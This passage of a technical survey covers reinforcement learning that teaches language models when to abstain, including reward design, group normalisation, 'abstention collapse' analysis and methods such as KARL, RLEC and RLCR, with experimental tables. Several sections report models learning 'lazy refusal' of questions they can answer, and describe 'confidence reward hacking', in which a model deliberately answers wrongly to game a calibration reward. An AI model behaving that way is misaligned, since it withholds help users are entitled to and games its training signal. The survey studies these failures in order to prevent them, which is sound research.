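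In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, which looks up information in several steps before answering. When abstaining earned no reward, the agent got 49.3% of questions right and declined 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got none right. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining is much easier than completing a search. Group normalisation could have made the problem worse by magnifying the small reward.

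Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Llama on Natural Questions with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and right answers became less common. The effect was strongest with 64 questions per update, where the model soon declined everything and stopped learning. They call this the "abstention trap". Accuracy also fell early on with larger batches of 128 and 256, but the fixed rewards did not always lead to total refusal. In their main comparison, Llama trained with these rewards declined 53.6% of questions, and Qwen declined 83.0%.

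### Why the KL term may not prevent collapse

The KL term ought to stop a model from drifting so far from its starting point. Che and colleagues explain why it may not, even without group normalisation. In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number it computes from the question. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The gradient, which determines how fast training changes v, is

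p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value of v. If answering loses points, m is negative and pushes v down, while the KL term pulls it back towards v₀. Both forces carry the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The pull back towards answering fades along with the push away from it.

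Declining everything also incurs only a small KL penalty. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, the KL divergence for always declining is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.002 points. The KL penalty would eventually stop the answer probability from falling, but Che and colleagues estimate that at β = 0.01 this would happen only at a probability of about 10⁻¹³.

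Their collapse result depends on three conditions:

- **Answering everything loses score on average.** The average q across the training questions is below the threshold t.
- **Questions share a bounded readout.** The model computes v as c₀ + c · φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 and the numbers c₀ and c are the same for every question. Losses on hard questions lower c₀, which also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.
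- **Abstention is an action during training.** The model itself chooses to answer or decline, and a declined question reveals nothing about whether its answer would have been right.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents collapse in the cases analysed. For example, if every question had its own v, v would fall for hard questions and rise for easy ones, as the threshold rule requires.

The speed of the collapse is easiest to see when all questions are alike and m is negative. Once p is small, v falls at a rate of |m| · p. A change in v changes p by p times as much, so

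dp/dt = −|m| · p², which gives p ≈ 1/(|m| · t).

Here t is training time, not the confidence threshold. The average reward is −|m| · p, or about −1/t. It is roughly −0.01 after 100 units of time and −0.001 after 1,000. For mixed questions, Che and colleagues prove that the average reward follows the same curve, up to logarithmic factors, for as long as the collapse lasts. A developer watching only the reward would see it improve quickly and then level off near zero.

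The collapse can be temporary. The shared numbers keep changing slowly, and the few remaining attempts shift towards questions that the model can answer. Once those attempts earn points on average, the answer rate starts to rise. The recovery time can depend very strongly on λ. In one simulation, the model recovered after about 7,400 units of time at λ = 4, but had not recovered after 10 million at λ = 4.5.

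GRPO changes how quickly the average loss shrinks. The loss falls like 1/t² while p is well above 1/G, and like 1/t again below that level. At p = 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and provide no reward signal. Some versions of GRPO discard these groups and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues show that this doesn't help, because the expected reward-driven change per sampled response stays the same.

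### Collapse in 1.5B and 7B models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They mixed TriviaQA and PopQA questions that the model usually got right with others it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They trained all the model's weights with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not have caused any collapse.

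They then tracked 500 held-out questions that the 1.5B model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model had kept its ability to answer, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to.

Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but left everything else unchanged, including the KL term. The median answer probability on the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs, which indicates that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. At the same step, the reward gradient had a size of 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The collapsed model's KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

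The 7B model was already more cautious before training, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. Its answer probability collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. At the end, the median answer probability was 1.0 but the average was 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. This was a single run, so it gives little idea of how long recovery usually takes.

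A smaller experiment tested the effects of group normalisation by training only the four numbers that control the decision to answer. As predicted, λ stopped having an effect when answers were rare. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of 4.

Che and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They built the question mixtures to satisfy their first condition, used only short questions and one family of models, and did not test refusals in the model's own words. Their theory leaves out features of ordinary training, such as the cap on each update. Their proof also does not cover standard transformers, which use the same weights for answers and refusals, although their experiments used such models.

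They also suggest two reasons why Wei and colleagues' TruthRL reduced errors without making the model decline everything. TruthRL uses λ = 1, so group normalisation cannot shift the threshold when answers are rare, and its training questions may not satisfy the first condition. The second reason may not fully explain the result, because Wei and colleagues' Llama, answering from memory, would have scored below zero if it had answered every test question, yet the copy trained at λ = 1 still answered about half of them. The training questions may have been easier, but a negative average score does not always lead to constant refusal.

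The medical experiments of Jha and colleagues also support this. At the highest penalty they tried, Granite and Qwen would both have had a negative average score if they answered every question, but only Granite ended up declining every question. This is consistent with the theory, in which a negative average score is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. A developer therefore can't use that condition alone to predict which runs will collapse.

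### What the logic puzzles add

The logic-puzzle runs of Mohamadi and colleagues partly fit the theory. The copy trained without a penalty was right about 84% of the time, which is below the thresholds of 0.91 at λ = 10 and 0.95 at λ = 20. At that final accuracy, answering everything would lose points at both penalties but gain points at λ = 1 and λ = 2. Neither copy trained at those two smaller penalties ended up declining everything.

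The λ = 10 copy recovered mainly on easy puzzles and kept declining hard ones, much as the theory predicts. The λ = 20 copy might also have recovered with more training. Its run lasted only 312 steps, while Che and colleagues' 7B model took more than 6,000 steps to recover. Their simulations show that a higher penalty can turn a short delay into a very long one.

But the puzzles are a weak test of the theory. The model was still learning to solve them, whereas the simplest version of the theory assumes q is fixed. The extra penalty for unfinished responses also favoured declining early in training. The theory doesn't explain why recovery took about 220 steps at λ = 10, or predict that λ = 20 would fail within the same run.

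### Removing the division

The simplest way to preserve the effect of the penalty's size is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, abstentions then get an advantage of 0.75 and wrong answers get −0.25 at λ = 1, compared with 7.5 and −2.5 at λ = 10. He and colleagues trained a model this way on many thresholds. Its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. When they put the division back, the abstention rates for different thresholds were nearly the same during training.

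Without the division, however, a large penalty produces large updates, which made training unstable until He and colleagues rescaled the rewards. Removing the division also isn't enough to prevent collapse, since the models in Che and colleagues' main experiments were trained without it and still collapsed.

### Teaching the task first

A supervised warm-up can reduce the number of groups that contain no right answer. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their search agent on 5,000 example searches by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how the agent then responded to different fixed rewards r for abstaining. Wrong-answer rates are calculated from the other two figures.

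| r | Equivalent λ | No warm-up: right / wrong / declined | With warm-up: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7% | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 99.9% | not reported |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0 / 7.9 / 92.1% | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | not reported | 46.9 / 19.3 / 33.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | not reported | 43.8 / 14.1 / 42.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | not reported | 42.6 / 13.3 / 44.1% |

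After the warm-up, the agent responded sensibly to a wide range of rewards. Some loss of right answers is expected when the penalty rises, although Zhang and colleagues criticise fixed rewards for lowering accuracy as they raise precision. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 lost only 1.9 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 8.0 wrong ones.

The outcome depends heavily on what the warm-up teaches. This warm-up taught the agent to search and answer, and the agent got 53.0% of questions right before reinforcement learning began. Jha and colleagues used a warm-up with random abstentions, and Granite became much more likely to decline after it. In the logic-puzzle run at λ = 20, a brief warm-up on the answer format did not prevent collapse.

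### Adjusting rewards to the model's ability

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the model's other responses to the same question. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it has shown it can answer.

They also split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ability-adjusted reward, and the other half score 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training for those questions, so they can't push the model towards constant refusal. The second stage uses the ability-adjusted reward for every question. The results below are for Natural Questions, and the score is right minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

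| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| | Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| | Fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL keeps more right answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues tested both models on four datasets, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. At λ = 1, KARL scores higher in seven of them. At λ = 3, the fixed reward scores higher in six, although it too was trained at λ = 1.

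This is partly because KARL's reward implies a lower threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group are all attempts. An abstention then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷, while an attempt earns 1 with probability q. Attempting is therefore better when q is above about 0.2, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.25. With groups of four, the threshold rises to about 0.32, and Gao and colleagues did find more abstention with these smaller groups (56.8% compared with 40.6%). But groups of sixteen made little difference.

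Most of KARL's advantage over the fixed reward seems to come from the two-stage training. When Gao and colleagues used the ability-adjusted reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% of questions right, got 14.0% wrong and declined the rest, for a score of 22.0, slightly below the fixed reward's 23.4. When the first stage used only right-or-nothing rewards, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and the model ended up declining nothing. Training on questions it could already answer about 90% of the time had almost the same effect, with an abstention rate of 0.5%.

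Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, measures the probability s that the model answers a question correctly before reinforcement learning. The base reward for abstaining is then 1 − s^γ, where γ is called the "courage" factor. Lowering γ reduces this reward. For s = 0.1, it is 0.9 at γ = 1 but only 0.37 at γ = 0.2. If the model's ability hasn't changed, attempting is better when s + s^γ > 1. The threshold for s is therefore 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.2, so changing γ has much the same effect as changing λ.

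AWA-RL also lowers the abstention reward when the model declines more questions in a batch than expected. This can slow a collapse but cannot reverse a complete one, because when every response in a group abstains, they all still get the same reward.

Without the warm-up, AWA-RL prevented the collapse that fixed rewards had caused. At γ = 0.2, the agent got 45.9% of questions right and 29.5% wrong and declined 24.6%. With the warm-up, the benefit was smaller. AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong, compared with 48.8% and 27.3% for a fixed reward of 0.2. Once the agent had learned to search, tuning a fixed reward worked about as well at a penalty of λ = 1, where the best fixed reward scored 29.7 per 100 questions and the best AWA-RL setting scored 29.9.

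### Reweighting the advantage of abstaining

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, leave the rewards at 1, 0 and −1 and change the advantages after normalisation. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. This term is the loss avoided by abstaining, 1 − p̂, minus the gain given up, p̂. Before adding it, they multiply it by a strength, which they set to 1 in their main runs.

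They make the change after normalisation because changing the reward itself would alter the group's mean and standard deviation, which on hard questions would reduce the advantage of the rare right answers. When they tried changing the reward itself, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, while F1 for abstention, which combines the share of abstentions that are justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, rose from 72.45 to 72.60.

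TIAR makes abstention depend more on how hard a question is, but it doesn't address the abstention trap. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, p̂ is 0, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. Gao and colleagues attribute the trap to groups like this. Groups with no attempts get no adjustment, so the method also cannot get a model that declines every question to start answering.

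Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions, with one run per setting. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which covers unanswerable, outdated and ambiguous questions. TIAR had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward. A method with no effect would have the higher F1 on at least 17 of 31 datasets about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Reducing the strength from 1 to 0.3 made both F1 and accuracy collapse, which suggests that the results are sensitive to the settings or to chance.

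### Signs of collapse in training logs

Average reward is a poor guide because it rises during a collapse. With the standard rewards, a model that declines everything gets exactly 0, so a curve that climbs from below and flattens just under zero is a warning sign. The following measurements can show whether the model is improving or falling silent:

| Quantity to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Answer rate on questions the starting model usually gets right | A sharp fall, while accuracy stays high when the prompt requires an answer |
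| Share of groups with only abstentions | A rise towards 100% |
| Share of mixed groups with only errors and abstentions | A large majority early in training |
| Reward and KL gradients | Both approach zero as the answer rate falls |
| Share of groups with all three outcomes, under GRPO | Too few for the size of λ to affect training |

A developer needs to measure the answer rate often, since Che and colleagues' models collapsed within ten steps. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out collapse, because it stays small even when a model declines everything. If the answer rate falls sharply, the developer can test whether the model still knows the answers before deciding whether to restart. The model may recover if training continues, as happened in the λ = 10 puzzle run, but once every group contains only abstentions, the rewards provide no signal for recovery.

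## Can one model follow a penalty chosen by the user?

A student checking homework and a nurse checking a dose may ask the same chatbot similar questions, but a wrong answer to the nurse is far more harmful. Mohamadi and colleagues' training method builds a single penalty λ into each model's weights, so each model suits only one kind of user. A developer who wanted to offer five penalties would have to train and run five models. It would be simpler if users could state the penalty, or the matching confidence threshold t, and one model adjusted to it.

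### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The simplest approach is to tell an existing model how its answer will be scored. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models released between May 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, "I don't know" scored 0 points and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On the medical questions from MedQA, they never abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At λ = 25, even the most accurate model, with 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions, would score −56, so every model would have done better by declining every question.

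Some models did decline more of GPQA's difficult science questions when the prompt stated a high penalty. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 20.8% at λ = 100. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. But at λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is 99% confident, and no model got more than about 74% of these questions right, so both still answered far too often.

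The models could apparently reason about the penalty without acting on it. On one ambiguous salary problem at λ = 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it risked losing 5 points and that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong answer. The prompt may have contributed by telling models to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which could suggest that they had to answer.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models from 2025, the latest being Gemini 3 Flash, released in December. How often the models abstained hardly changed as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. The threshold rule can be applied to a model's own stated confidence to determine whether it should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that matched this rule ranged from 12% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.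 Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Other tests did find that models respond to the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, summarises several. In one from 2025, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. They made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. In another, large models abstained more as the requested threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. A model can therefore abstain too often at a low threshold as well as too rarely at a high one.

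A third test, I-CALM, found that models respond much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. In theory, either can set the threshold. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves t from 0.5 to 0.75, and so does keeping the penalty at 1 and giving half a point for abstaining. Models might therefore respond better to the same threshold if the user states it as a reward for abstaining.

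These results come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. The late-2025 models that Kalai and colleagues tested also scored below 0. Later models could behave differently, especially if their developers have started training them on penalised scores.

### Varying the penalty during training

If prompting alone is unreliable, a developer can put a different confidence target in each training prompt and score the response by that target. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, call this explicit risk thresholding. For each training problem, they drew a target t at random between 0 and 1, stated t and the scoring rule in the prompt, and gave a wrong answer a penalty of t/(1 − t).

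Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for school students. The model's refusals and errors hardly depended on the stated target, t. It declined to answer too often even at t = 0, where a guess can never lose points, and often got fewer answers right than a model trained with the ordinary reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that sampling targets across the whole range made the optimisation too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

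Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, stating in the prompt a penalty λ drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose steadily with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained copies.

Their explanation is that a model can do well by learning a compromise. Training maximises the average of

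(share right) − λ · (share wrong)

over the sampled values of λ. If the model behaves the same way at every λ, this becomes (share right) − 3.6 · (share wrong), because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. A model can therefore ignore the number in the prompt and act as if λ were always 3.6. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a copy at a fixed penalty of 3.6 for comparison, and it slightly outperformed the mixed-penalty one.

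The mixed-penalty model had little to gain from adapting more closely to each penalty. Using the separate copy trained for each penalty gives an average of 0.682 points per problem over the five penalties, while using the λ = 2 copy for all of them gives 0.654. Most of the difference comes from λ = 10, so the training reward provided little incentive to distinguish the lower penalties. A task with more doubtful questions would provide a stronger one.

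### How RLEC keeps the targets apart

He and colleagues argue that earlier failures came from the training method, not from any limit on what one model can learn. Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), drops group normalisation so that the size of the penalty still matters, and rescales the rewards so that prompts with very high targets do not dominate the updates.

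The rescaling multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number the developer chooses:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b;
- an abstention earns 0;
- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b − 1).

This leaves the threshold at t but changes how much each target influences training, as the table shows.

| Target t | b = 0: right / wrong | b = 0.5: right / wrong | b = 1: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
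| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

At b = 0, the penalty for a wrong answer is 81 times larger at a target of 0.9 than at a target of 0.1. This difference strongly teaches the model to treat the two prompts differently, but it also produces large, erratic updates. At b = 1, no reward is larger than 1, but much of the difference between targets disappears. The gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is (1 − t)^(b − 1), which equals 1 for every target when b = 1. A group that contains right and wrong answers but no abstentions then gives the same signal at every target.

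He et al. therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The model first learns to distinguish the targets through large differences in reward, and the smaller rewards then keep the later updates stable.

To train Qwen3-4B-Base, He and colleagues used 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test of reading and reasoning. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The target was 0 in a tenth of the prompts and otherwise lay between 0 and 0.9. When the target was 0, they scored an abstention as a wrong answer so that the model would still learn to answer when required.

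Tests of the separate parts support the design, though not every detail. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it clearly distinguished them only after about 400 training steps. With b fixed at 1, it treated all the targets nearly alike.

The final results support the schedule less strongly. Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 both scored slightly better than the schedule across all targets. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it best preserved accuracy when the model had to answer. Over all test questions, that accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 57.0% and 57.2% for the fixed values. The clearest difference was on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Each setting had only one training run, so these differences could be due to chance.

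### Does normalisation explain the earlier failures?

The studies used different optimisers, so comparing them partly tests He and colleagues' explanation. The group-normalised version of RLEC in the table below differs from the full method only in that it divides by the standard deviation.

| Training run | Group normalisation | Response to the stated target or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | yes (GRPO) | almost none |
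| He and colleagues' repeat of that method | yes (GRPO) | almost none |
| RLEC with normalisation restored | yes | almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, mixed penalties | no (Dr. GRPO) | 8 points of abstention |
| RLEC with b = 1 throughout | no | almost none |
| RLEC with b = 0 throughout | no | clear but unstable |
| RLEC | no | about 30 points of abstention |

Normalisation is a convincing explanation for Wu and colleagues' result. They showed only the first 60 training steps, but He and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained for about 590, which makes a short run a less likely cause. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 responses did not help either, although it makes groups with all three outcomes more likely.

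*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a related effect in separate models trained with GRPO, using the TruthRL method of Wei and colleagues with five different rewards for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the models answered almost everything. Raising this reward to −0.9, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.05, sharply reduced the number of answers. Raising it further, up to 0, did not make the models progressively more cautious. Normalisation would cause such an abrupt change in groups containing only errors and abstentions.

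But normalisation cannot explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits the division. Their rewards also match RLEC's at b = 0, where He and colleagues' model did learn to distinguish the targets. Mohamadi and colleagues' run was much shorter, at 150 steps, and the weak incentive to abstain on MATH probably mattered too, since the starting model already solved most of the problems. HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs give a model much more reason to abstain. Nobody has trained the same model on both tasks for the same number of steps, so these explanations remain untested.

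The b = 1 run shows that removing normalisation isn't enough, because the rewards must also differ enough between targets to affect what the model learns.

### Does the model meet the target?

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, RLEC's conditional accuracy, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 68% to 81%, along with the abstention rate described earlier. In tests by He and colleagues, the models trained with the ordinary reward, TruthRL's fixed penalty and the method of Wu and colleagues hardly changed. RLEC's model therefore follows the target, but its average of 81% at the highest setting is below the 90% target.

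Control was finest on AIME. He et al. tested targets at intervals of 0.01, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, and abstention rose smoothly as the target increased. At low targets, the model removed many wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones. It continued to respond to changes in the target up to 0.95, although the targets used in training went no higher than 0.90. Conditional accuracy generally met or exceeded the target.

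They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Raising its response limit from 4,096 to about 16,000 tokens gave it more room to reason and increased its accuracy on AIME from 27% to 39% when it had to answer. It also abstained less at a target of 0.9 on the mathematics problems used to monitor training. This is appropriate because a model that can solve more problems should decline fewer at the same target.

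The results are much worse for short factual questions, which the model must answer from memory. He et al. gave each response a score of 1 − t if it was right, −t if it was wrong and 0 if the model abstained, then averaged the scores over ten values of the target t, from 0 to 0.9.

| Benchmark and model | Right when forced to answer | Score if it always answered | RLEC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
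| SimpleQA Verified, 4B | 4.8% | −0.40 | −0.107 |
| SimpleQA Verified, 30B | 8.3% | −0.37 | −0.132 |
| AA-Omniscience, 4B | 14.2% | −0.31 | −0.048 |
| AA-Omniscience, 30B | 20.0% | −0.25 | −0.015 |

RLEC's models avoided much of the loss that always answering would have caused, but they would have scored higher by declining every question. On SimpleQA Verified, they also chose poorly which questions to answer. The 30B model's conditional accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.368, compared with about 0.375 if it had answered everything. It therefore seems to have been hardly more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than it would have been on the full set.

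He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, so the model can answer few of them correctly. That explains why the model cannot score far above 0, but not why it scores below 0, since a model that knows almost nothing could stay near 0 by declining almost every question.

Another possible explanation is the training data. The mathematics problems contain the information needed to solve them, and the HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs. The model could learn to abstain when a paragraph is missing without learning to notice that it cannot recall a fact. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a task that could test this, with short factual questions, a requested threshold and no documents.

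### Reporting a probability instead

A model can give an answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1 and leave the threshold t to a program, which shows the answer if c is at least t and "I don't know" otherwise. Changing the penalty then requires changing only t, so the same response can serve users with different thresholds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

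y − (c − y)².

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and that outcome. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

This reward looks quite different from a penalty for false claims, but it is the same penalty averaged over all possible thresholds. On the scale of 1 − t, 0 and −t, an answer scores y − t if the program shows it and 0 if the program withholds it. The program shows it for every t from 0 up to c. Adding up these scores and doubling the result gives

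2 ∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = 2cy − c².

Expanding the RLCR reward gives y − c² + 2cy − y². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, so the two cancel and leave 2cy − c² again. He and colleagues prove this link, which means that RLEC and RLCR train for nearly the same goal. RLEC scores each response at one randomly chosen target, while RLCR scores it at every target at once.

The formula also rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly. If its answer has probability q of being right, the average reward for reporting confidence c is 2cq − c². This is highest at c = q, where it equals q². A score that is highest on average only when the forecaster reports the true probability is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Because q² grows with q, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

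Some rewards for honest confidence lack this second property. With the Brier score alone, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. If the reward is y − k(c − y)², honest reporting earns an average of q − kq(1 − q), while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. At k = 2, the average for honest reporting is negative whenever q is below 0.5, so the model would do better to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose than to try them. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value at which trying is never worse.

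Tan, Lin and colleagues also prove that the link holds when a developer gives some thresholds more weight than others. The weighted average of the penalised score still rewards honest confidence and the best available answer, as long as every threshold has some weight. This could be useful if the developer expects most users to choose high penalties.

The choice of weights affects how heavily training penalises overconfidence. If the developer averages the standard rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) with equal weight on every t, a right answer given with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.99 loses about 3.6 points. The loss has no limit as c approaches 1, whereas under RLCR it cannot exceed 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models trained with rewards like the unlimited one tend to be less confident than models trained with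 more lenient rewards.

### What Wu and colleagues found with confidence reports

After explicit thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues tried two ways of obtaining a probability. In the first, the model stated its confidence. They averaged the penalised score over all thresholds with equal weight, which gave the RLCR reward. They also tried weights concentrated near 0 and 1, which gave a logarithmic reward that punishes confident errors more heavily.

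The second way took confidence from a critic instead of having the model state it. The critic is a second network that PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, trains to predict the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found this to be a strong baseline, although it means keeping the critic after training.

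The researchers measured success by the ratio of right to wrong answers. They divided the ratio over all thresholds by the ratio when the model answered everything, then took the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, another set of difficult mathematics problems, their 4B model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. If these are natural logarithms, the confidence filter multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the 4B model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

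The measure shows improvement over each model's own starting ratio, and a model with many errors has more to remove, so this result doesn't mean that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5. The small model had also trained on mathematics with this kind of reward. On SimpleQA, which was unlike its training data, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging for factual questions, but a model that gives almost every answer a similar low confidence can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

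Wu and colleagues also had the model report its confidence in each step of its final answer. Deleting an uncertain step can make a mathematical solution incoherent, so they propose highlighting it for the reader instead. They had no labels for individual steps and trained the confidence values only on whether the final answer was correct. The gain was smaller for individual steps, at 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a biography, where claims depend less on one another, a program could delete each claim whose confidence falls below the user's threshold, as Liu and Wang did with a fixed threshold of 0.8.

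Reporting confidence also avoids one cause of abstention collapse. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe depends on abstentions, which hide whether the model's answer would have been right. A model that reports its confidence answers every question during training, so it keeps receiving this information.

### RLEC and RLCR on the same tests

He and colleagues trained both methods on the same data. For RLCR, they applied the threshold outside the model, to its stated confidence. In the table, "shortfall" is the average amount by which conditional accuracy fell below the target. The score is again an average over ten targets. Pooled figures count every question equally, so large benchmarks have more influence. The last column weights each benchmark equally.

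| Model | Training | Right when forced to answer, pooled | Shortfall, pooled | Score, pooled | Score, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary reward | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 | 0.072 |
| | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.173 |
| | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| 30B | Ordinary reward | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.088 |
| | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

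Both methods improve on the ordinary reward, and the models lose little of their ability to answer. RLCR scores higher with the 4B model, and RLEC scores higher with the 30B model.

RLCR's large shortfall at 4B probably comes from how He and colleagues calculated it. They count a model's accuracy as 0 at any target where it declines every question. A model that never reports a confidence of 0.9 or more would decline everything at the highest target, and this alone adds 0.9/10 = 0.090 to its shortfall. RLCR's shortfall is exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks. RLCR may therefore have met the requested accuracy at lower targets, and it seems to have been too cautious at the highest one rather than overconfident.

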